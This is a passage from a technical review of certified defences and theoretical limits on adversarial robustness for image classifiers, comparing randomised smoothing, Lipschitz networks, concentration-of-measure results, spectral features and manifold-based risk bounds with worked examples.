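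The extra computation comes at prediction time. Nobody can compute $p_a$ exactly for a deep network, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound from a finite number of noisy copies. Hedayatnia and colleagues use 10,000 copies and allow a 0.1% chance of error per image. Even if all 10,000 agree, the certified radius can't exceed about $3.2\sigma$. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

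Set against the four conditions, the methods compare as follows:

| | Assumption about the data | Control inside the perturbation set | Proved to need fewer examples | Valid for the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSP's density argument | extreme density, which images lack | no | no | no |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | only i.i.d. test data | yes | no | yes, apart from rounding |
| Randomised smoothing | only i.i.d. test data | yes, in Euclidean distance | no | yes, with a chosen confidence |
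| Rounding of binary data | two widely separated pixel values | yes | yes, against linear classifiers | yes |

The methods in the middle rows get their guarantees without a relational prior. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) remark in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that almost all certified defences ignore the structure of the data. Their own certificate is an exception, because the shape of its safe regions depends on selected training points.

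### Putting a prior inside a certified classifier

Smoothing also suggests a way to use a prior without proving a theorem about it. Hedayatnia and colleagues pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, which removes most of the noise before the classifier sees it. The diffusion model encodes a lot of information about photographs, which nobody has to prove correct. If it denoises badly, the votes split and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate stays valid.

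On ImageNet, this method certified 64% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. The 64% comes from only 100 test images, so its standard error is almost five points, but this is small relative to the 41.6-point gap. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the prior, because the smoothed classifier also relies on a large pretrained network.

LSP could be used in the same way. One would train the underlying classifier on noisy images with and without the penalty, smooth both versions and compare their certified accuracy across training sets of 10,000 to 50,000 images. Wei and colleagues did not run this experiment, which would replace their upper bounds on robustness with lower bounds that no later attack could overturn. It would also show how many training images the prior saves.

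## Assumptions about the data that come with theorems

Any proof that a limited number of examples is enough for robustness needs an assumption about the data, because on some distributions no realistic classifier is robust. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) proves that a classifier with even a small error rate is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations whenever the inputs have a property called concentration of measure.

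### Why a few errors can be close to everything

Let the inputs be random strings of 10,000 bits. The number of ones averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose a classifier errs only on strings with at least 5,117 ones, which is about 1% of them. About half of all strings have at least 5,000 ones, so an adversary who can turn 117 zeros into ones can cause an error on about half of all strings. An adversary who can change 233 bits can cause an error on 99%. These perturbations are small, since two random strings differ in about 5,000 places.

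Gathering all the errors at one extreme, as here, is the best arrangement for the classifier, since scattered errors would be closer to more strings. The fraction of bits an adversary must change also shrinks as the strings get longer. With a million bits, an adversary can get from half of all inputs to an error region containing 1% of them by changing about 1,160 bits, which is 0.12% of the string, compared with 1.2% in the earlier example.

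The general theorem uses a function $\alpha(b)$, the largest share of inputs that can lie further than $b$ from a set containing at least half of the probability. If a classifier's error rate is above $\alpha(b)$, an adversary with budget $b$ can cause errors on more than half of all inputs. Suppose instead that at least half of the inputs were safe, meaning further than $b$ from every error. All but a share $\alpha(b)$ of inputs would then lie within $b$ of a safe input. The share of errors is larger than $\alpha(b)$, so at least one error would lie within $b$ of a safe input, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't depend on the training method or the amount of data. Mahloujifar and colleagues list many distributions where $\alpha(b)$ falls quickly as $b$ grows, including every distribution with independent coordinates when the budget is the number of coordinates the adversary can change.

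Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the same effect on spheres in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so in high dimensions nearly all of the sphere lies close to its equator. In 500 dimensions, a cap that holds 1% of the sphere starts only 0.10 above the equator. If a classifier's errors fill that cap, a typical point is about 0.1 from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

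"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers to distinguish a sphere of radius 1 from one of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After 50 million examples the network made no mistakes on 20 million fresh ones, but gradient descent along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. A network whose decision boundary could only be an ellipsoid learned one with no errors at all from the same 50 million examples. With one million examples, more than 300 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, although the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. The right structural prior made perfect robustness learnable here, but learning it still took a lot of data.

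Photographs and digits are not spread out like points on a sphere. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images, with an average distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. For an ordinary convolutional network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. So concentration does not explain why that network was so fragile, and a better network could have been more robust with the same number of errors.

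### What a low dimension changes

Mahloujifar and colleagues mention that such results can be applied to images by assuming that a smooth generator makes each image from a list of $k$ independent normal numbers. At least half of all such lists lie within 2.33 of any error region that holds 1% of the probability, whatever $k$ is. However, two random lists are typically $\sqrt{2k}$ apart, so 2.33 is a small perturbation only when $k$ is large.

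For a rough idea of the numbers, suppose that the generator stretches all directions equally and that two random images are 20 apart, as on CIFAR-10. A classifier with a 1% error rate then has an error within the following distance of at least half of all images:

| Latent dimension $k$ | Distance to an error, at most |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7.4 |
| 360 | 1.7 |
| 3,072 | 0.6 |

If the data has 3,072 latent dimensions and a classifier has a 1% error rate, an adversary with a Euclidean budget of 1.74 would defeat the classifier on at least half of the images. That budget is the length of a change of 8/255 in every value of an image. With 20 latent dimensions, the argument doesn't rule out a robust classifier, but it doesn't show that one exists either.

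### How little space the data must fill

Pal and colleagues asked what a distribution must look like if a robust classifier exists. They scale inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions and assume that no allowed perturbation leaves the ball. If some classifier has a robust risk of at most $\delta$ at radius $\epsilon$, then at least one class has all but a share $\delta$ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most

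$$C\,e^{-n\epsilon},$$

where $C$ is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. A robustly classified input has to be at least $\epsilon$ inside this region, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume lies near its surface. With $n=3{,}072$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, less than one part in $10^{140}$ of the volume is far enough inside.

This condition is much weaker than it sounds. The assumption that perturbations stay within the ball already confines the data to a smaller ball of radius $1-\epsilon$, whose volume is at most $e^{-n\epsilon}$ times that of the full ball. Even data spread evenly over the smaller ball would therefore fill an exponentially small share of the full one. The theorem is informative only when the class's region is itself a tiny part of the ball. Pal and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that a classifier which always gives the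 same answer implies very little concentration.

Small volume is not sufficient either, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition also requires the classes to be separated. Suppose each class $k$ has all but $\delta$ of its probability in a set $S_k$, and at most $\gamma$ of its probability lies within $2\epsilon$ of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust risk of at most $\delta+\gamma$. It assigns everything within $\epsilon$ of $S_k$ to class $k$, except where these enlarged sets overlap.

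Their example on a sphere shows why the earlier impossibility results do not rule out robustness for such data. All points of one class lie within an angle of 0.1 of a fixed pole, with every angle up to 0.1 equally likely, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut between the classes makes no errors. An adversary who can move points by an angle of 0.01 succeeds only on the tenth of the first class nearest the cut, and in 100 dimensions almost none of the second class is near the cut. If the classes are equally common, the robust risk is about 5%. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) gives a lower bound on vulnerability for classes on a sphere that weakens as the peak density of the class rises. In this example the density is unbounded at the pole, so the bound gives no information.

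### Certified regions from a union of subspaces

Pal and colleagues also constructed a classifier for data that lie near a few low-dimensional flat subspaces, one per class. It rebuilds each input $x$ from training examples $s_1,\dots,s_M$ by solving

$$\min_{c,e}\ \|c\|_1+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|e\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x=c_1s_1+\cdots+c_Ms_M+e.$$

The penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients favours using few examples, and $e$ is the part of the input left unexplained.

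In the equivalent geometric problem, the classifier finds the point closest to $\lambda x$ in the polyhedron of all vectors $d$ with $|\langle s_i,d\rangle|\le 1$ for every training example $s_i$. Each face that this point touches corresponds to a training example, and the input gets the majority label of those examples. An altered input that projects onto the same face gets its label from the same examples, so the label cannot change.

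With two training examples, a cat at $(1,0)$ and a dog at $(0,1)$, and $\lambda=2$, the polyhedron is the square with corners at $(\pm1,\pm1)$. For the input $(0.9,0.1)$, the point to project is $(1.8,0.2)$, and the nearest point of the square is $(1,0.2)$. This point lies only on the cat's side, so the answer is "cat", as it is for every input whose first coordinate is above 0.5 and whose second is between −0.5 and 0.5. A perturbation of 0.4 in the wrong direction can move the input out of this region, but the answer is still "cat" if the input moves to $(100,0.1)$.

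The certified region is therefore larger than any Euclidean ball in some directions and quite narrow in others. Its shape comes from relations between training examples. The certificate covers every point in the region, whereas the LSP penalty does not. The proof that the label stays constant doesn't need the subspace assumption, but the assumption affects whether the label is correct and whether the region is large enough to be useful.

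On MNIST, Pal and colleagues' classifier was about 97% accurate with 10,000 training images scaled to length 1. To compare it with randomised smoothing, they attacked the smoothed network with perturbations inside their own classifier's certified regions, where that classifier's labels cannot change. Perturbations of length 0.4 reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to below the 10% expected from guessing. Randomised smoothing could not certify robustness to perturbations longer than 0.06.

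This comparison favours Pal and colleagues' method, because the adversary may use only perturbations that their certificate covers. They also ran smoothing with only 100 noisy copies per image, which caps its radius at about $1.5\sigma$ at their confidence level, compared with $3.2\sigma$ for the 10,000 copies that Hedayatnia and colleagues used. Pal and colleagues describe the two certificates as complementary, since smoothing also certifies perturbations outside the regions that their own certificate covers.

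The CIFAR-10 experiments apply the method to embeddings from other networks. A region in the embedding does not bound the effect of changing pixels, and LSP's use of MoCo has the same gap. The construction also assumes clean training examples that lie exactly on the subspaces, and there is no bound on how many are needed.

### Features from a neighbour graph

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to providing a certificate for a relational prior. Its method computes a number for each example from the example's neighbours and bounds how much an adversary can change these numbers.

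It links two examples whenever their distance is at most some threshold $T$. It then assigns a value $v_i$ to each example so that linked examples have similar values, by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{linked } i,j}(v_i-v_j)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i v_i=0,\quad \sum_i v_i^2=1.$$

The constraints rule out giving every example the same value. The sum is the neighbour penalty of manifold regularisation with a weight of 1 for close pairs and 0 for others. The values that minimise it form the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian matrix, and the minimum is the second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$. The third-smallest, $\lambda_3$, is the lowest sum possible when the values must also be uncorrelated with that eigenvector.

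Suppose the adversary moves every example by up to $\epsilon$. No distance between two examples changes by more than $2\epsilon$, so the new graph contains every link of the graph with threshold $T-2\epsilon$ and no link that is absent at $T+2\epsilon$. Write $\lambda^-$ and $\lambda^+$ for the eigenvalues at these thresholds. Up to a change of sign for all examples at once, the list of values then moves by at most

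$$2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^+-\lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^--\lambda_2^-}}.$$

The proof compares the values after the attack, $v'$, with the solution on the sparser graph. It splits $v'$ into a part along that solution and a part of length $\beta$ at right angles to it. Removing links can only lower the sum, so the sum for $v'$ on the sparser graph is at most $\lambda_2^+$. That sum is also at least $(1-\beta^2)\lambda_2^-+\beta^2\lambda_3^-$, by the definition of the eigenvalues. Rearranging gives $\beta^2\le(\lambda_2^+-\lambda_2^-)/(\lambda_3^--\lambda_2^-)$. The same argument applies to the values before the attack, and the triangle inequality combines the two bounds.

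For example, take two clusters of 50 examples each, with links between all pairs in the same cluster even at the lower threshold. If no links join the clusters at the higher threshold, then $\lambda_2^+=\lambda_2^-=0$ and the features cannot change. Every example in one cluster has the value 0.1 and every example in the other has −0.1.

If a single link between the clusters appears at the higher threshold, $\lambda_2^+$ is at most 0.04 and $\lambda_3^-$ is 50, so the bound is 0.08. No value can change sign, even if the adversary moves all 100 examples at once. With 25 such links, only 1% of the possible ones, the bound rises to 0.4, which would allow up to 16 values to change sign.

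Unlike LSP's density argument, this result covers every perturbation of size $\epsilon$, because the triangle inequality limits the graph no matter what lies between the examples. A developer can also compute the eigenvalues from the data. Garg and colleagues extend the theorem to new inputs, which join the graph one at a time while the training examples stay fixed. If the training set is "sufficiently large" and the gap between $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ is wide on average, the guarantee fails on at most 5% of inputs, for 95% of training sets. The theorem doesn't specify how large the set must be, so it can't show that the method saves examples. It also concerns features, which need not contain information about the label.

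High dimension causes a further problem because distances between examples tend to be nearly equal. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates, two inputs are about 566 apart if they share a class and about 600 apart otherwise. An adversary who changes each coordinate by 0.5 moves an input by 50, which is more than the difference of 34. Lowering a threshold of 583 by this amount, to 533, leaves a new input with no links, and raising it to 633 links the input to everything. At the lower threshold, the graph splits into three pieces, so $\lambda_2^-$ and $\lambda_3^-$ are both zero and the bound is infinite. Yet a linear classifier trained on ten examples is almost perfectly robust on these data.

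Nearly constant distances between random points can also help. In the two-spheres problem, random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and points on different spheres are about 1.64 apart. Linking points less than about 1.49 apart therefore connects the points on the inner sphere and leaves each outer point isolated. Garg and colleagues prove that, for perturbations up to 0.0375, the resulting features separate the spheres except on an exponentially small share of inputs, using a modest number of training examples. Small perturbations still caused errors in the ordinary network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on 50 million examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier also fails, because outer points are closer to the inner sphere than to one another. However, classifying each input by its length would solve the problem without comparing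 examples.

The experiments on real images are preliminary. On MNIST, a linear classifier on 20 spectral features did better than an adversarially trained network under large enough perturbations. But the attacks were made for that network and then transferred to the spectral classifier, so this result probably overstates the spectral classifier's robustness. The researchers also trained a network to distinguish each of the 45 pairs of digits. Pairs with a larger theoretical bound tended to have a higher error under attack, with a correlation of 0.52 after removing one outlier. Garg and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that if any robust feature exists, a spectral feature is robust too, but they note that a useful bound would often need an extremely large dataset.

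### Separated classes

A simpler assumption is that examples of different classes never lie close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that this holds for real image datasets, where the gaps between classes are larger than the perturbations used to test robustness. They concluded that a classifier on these benchmarks does not have to give up accuracy to be robust.

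If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, it is easy to write down a perfectly robust classifier. Let $d_+(x)$ and $d_-(x)$ be the distances from $x$ to the nearest possible positive and negative inputs, and set

$$f(x)=\frac{d_-(x)-d_+(x)}{2r}.$$

For a positive input, $d_+$ is zero and $d_-$ is at least $2r$, so the score $f$ is at least 1. Each distance changes by at most as much as the input moves, so $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. By the margin theorem, no perturbation shorter than $r$ changes the prediction.

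Computing $f$ requires the distance to every possible cat and every possible dog, so we would already need to know which images are cats and which are dogs. If we use only the training examples, the rule becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier. Its guaranteed radius is $r$ minus half the distance from the input to the nearest training example of its own class, and that distance is large in pixel space. Similarly, a robust linear classifier exists in the Gaussian model, but a learner cannot find it from one example.

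The measurement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because almost any finite set of images without near-duplicates is separated, whatever its labels. If each image in CIFAR-10 were relabelled by a coin toss, the two classes would still be far apart in the sample, and a smooth function could fit them, but it would be useless on new images. Human vision provides better evidence that photographs are separated, since people give about 93% of images altered by 8/255 their original label, by Bartoldson and colleagues' count.

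Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to training methods, which either do not make the network smooth enough around the data or do not make it generalise well enough. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved generalisation in their experiments. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses that the amount of training data is important. On this account, separation establishes only that good robust classifiers exist, and finding one may still take more examples or a further prior.

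### Perturbations along and away from the data

If natural images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all pixel values, an adversary can move an image along the surface or away from it. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a separate risk for each kind of movement. The in-manifold risk $R_{\text{in}}$ allows only perturbations that end on the surface, and the normal risk $R_{\text{nor}}$ allows only those that leave it at right angles.

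They prove, for perturbations that are small relative to the curvature of the surface, that

$$R_\epsilon\le R+R_{\text{nor}}(\epsilon)+R_{\text{in}}(2\epsilon)+N(\epsilon).$$

Here $R_\epsilon$ is the robust risk and $R$ is the ordinary risk. The last term, $N$, is the share of inputs that are safe under both restricted kinds of attack but have a neighbour on the surface that is vulnerable to a normal attack.

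The proof starts from a successful attack that moves $x$ to $x'$. Let $x''$ be the point on the surface closest to $x'$. Then $x''$ is within $2\epsilon$ of $x$. If the classifier errs at $x''$, the error counts towards the in-manifold risk. Otherwise, its answer changes between $x''$ and $x'$, so $x''$ is vulnerable to a normal attack.

The extra term can make up almost the whole risk. Suppose the surface is the line segment from 0 to 1 in a plane, every point on it is labelled positive, and $\epsilon=0.1$. The classifier predicts positive up to a distance of 1 from the line, except above and below 100 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.0001 long, where it predicts positive only up to a distance of 0.05. The ordinary and in-manifold risks are zero. Only points in these intervals are vulnerable to a perpendicular attack, so the normal risk is 1%. But every point on the line is within 0.01 of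 an interval, so a diagonal perturbation of about 0.051 can reach the error region from anywhere on the line, and the robust risk is 100%.

The normal risk in this construction only approaches zero as the intervals become more numerous and their total length shrinks, although Zhang and colleagues' abstract describes it as zero. The difference matters because their theorem removes the extra term when the normal risk is exactly zero, so the robust risk is then at most the ordinary risk plus the in-manifold risk at $2\epsilon$. A low measured normal risk does not guarantee this bound, since a small share of vulnerable inputs can lie close to all the others.

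A neighbour penalty on clean images provides no information about directions normal to the data manifold, whereas adversarial training and the noisy copies used in randomised smoothing cover those directions. A relational prior could therefore help most with the in-manifold term, while another method controls the normal term.

### The inputs that a network assigns to a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) consider the dimension of the set of inputs a network accepts, rather than the dimension of the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. They hypothesise that adversarial examples exist because this set fills so much of the input space that every image is close to it.

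To sample the set for "cat", they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the network's probability of "cat", clipping values to the permitted range, until it passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of many such samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$\frac{(\lambda_1+\cdots+\lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\cdots+\lambda_D^2}.$$

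One estimate of the data's dimension equals $D$ if the data vary equally in all $D$ directions and 1 if they vary in only one. The other compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances tend to be more similar in higher dimensions. With limited samples, this estimate is too low for high-dimensional sets.

| CIFAR-10, out of 3,072 dimensions | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
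|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sampled sets of lower dimension, and lower-dimensional sets were further from the starting noise. The relation between dimension and robustness also appeared on ImageNet, where an ordinary network's samples had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Most samples looked like noise to people, but in a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from a few classes with especially low participation ratios, such as deer (80) and dog (133), showed recognisable animals.

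Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model to explain why dimension should matter. Let the set be a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a $D$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an expected squared difference of 1/6, and each direction that the ellipsoid lacks contributes this amount in full. In directions that it does have, only the part of the distance beyond its surface counts.

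In the simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives only about 11 for the full-dimensional case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Even a squared distance of 50 is a Euclidean distance of about 7, four times what an adversary at 8/255 can cover. The toy model explains the direction of the effect but not its size, since real networks came much closer to the starting noise than it predicts.

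The correlation does not show that a lower dimension causes robustness, because the sampling method could produce much of the correlation on its own. Random noise varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions, and a tiny change is enough to make an ordinary network classify it as a cat, so the samples keep the dimension of the noise. A robust network requires a larger change, which moves the samples further from the noise. If the search started from photographs instead, tiny changes would again be enough for an ordinary network, and the participation ratio of its samples would stay near 10. Salvatore and colleagues checked that distances from photographs and from noise are closely related across networks, but this does not test whether the dimension depends on the starting point.

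The cut-off of 0.9 also selects more extreme inputs for robust networks, because they give correctly classified photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give them 95% or more. This could affect the measured dimension.

The comparison is also mismatched, because it sets everything a network accepts against photographs alone. People would still accept a cat photograph with a little noise in any pixel, so the full set of images that people call cats extends in all 3,072 directions. The same is true of any robust classifier, which has to accept small changes in every direction. This mismatch has little effect on the participation ratio, because noise of 8/255 adds very little variance and would leave the figure for photographs near 10. The neighbour estimate is more sensitive to it because it depends on the smallest distances.

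None of the 18 networks was trained to lower this dimension. Training one to do so without adversarial examples, then measuring its accuracy under AutoAttack, would directly test the hypothesis. If robustness rose, developers could impose low dimension as a structural prior, although it would still need a theorem linking the dimension to robust risk.
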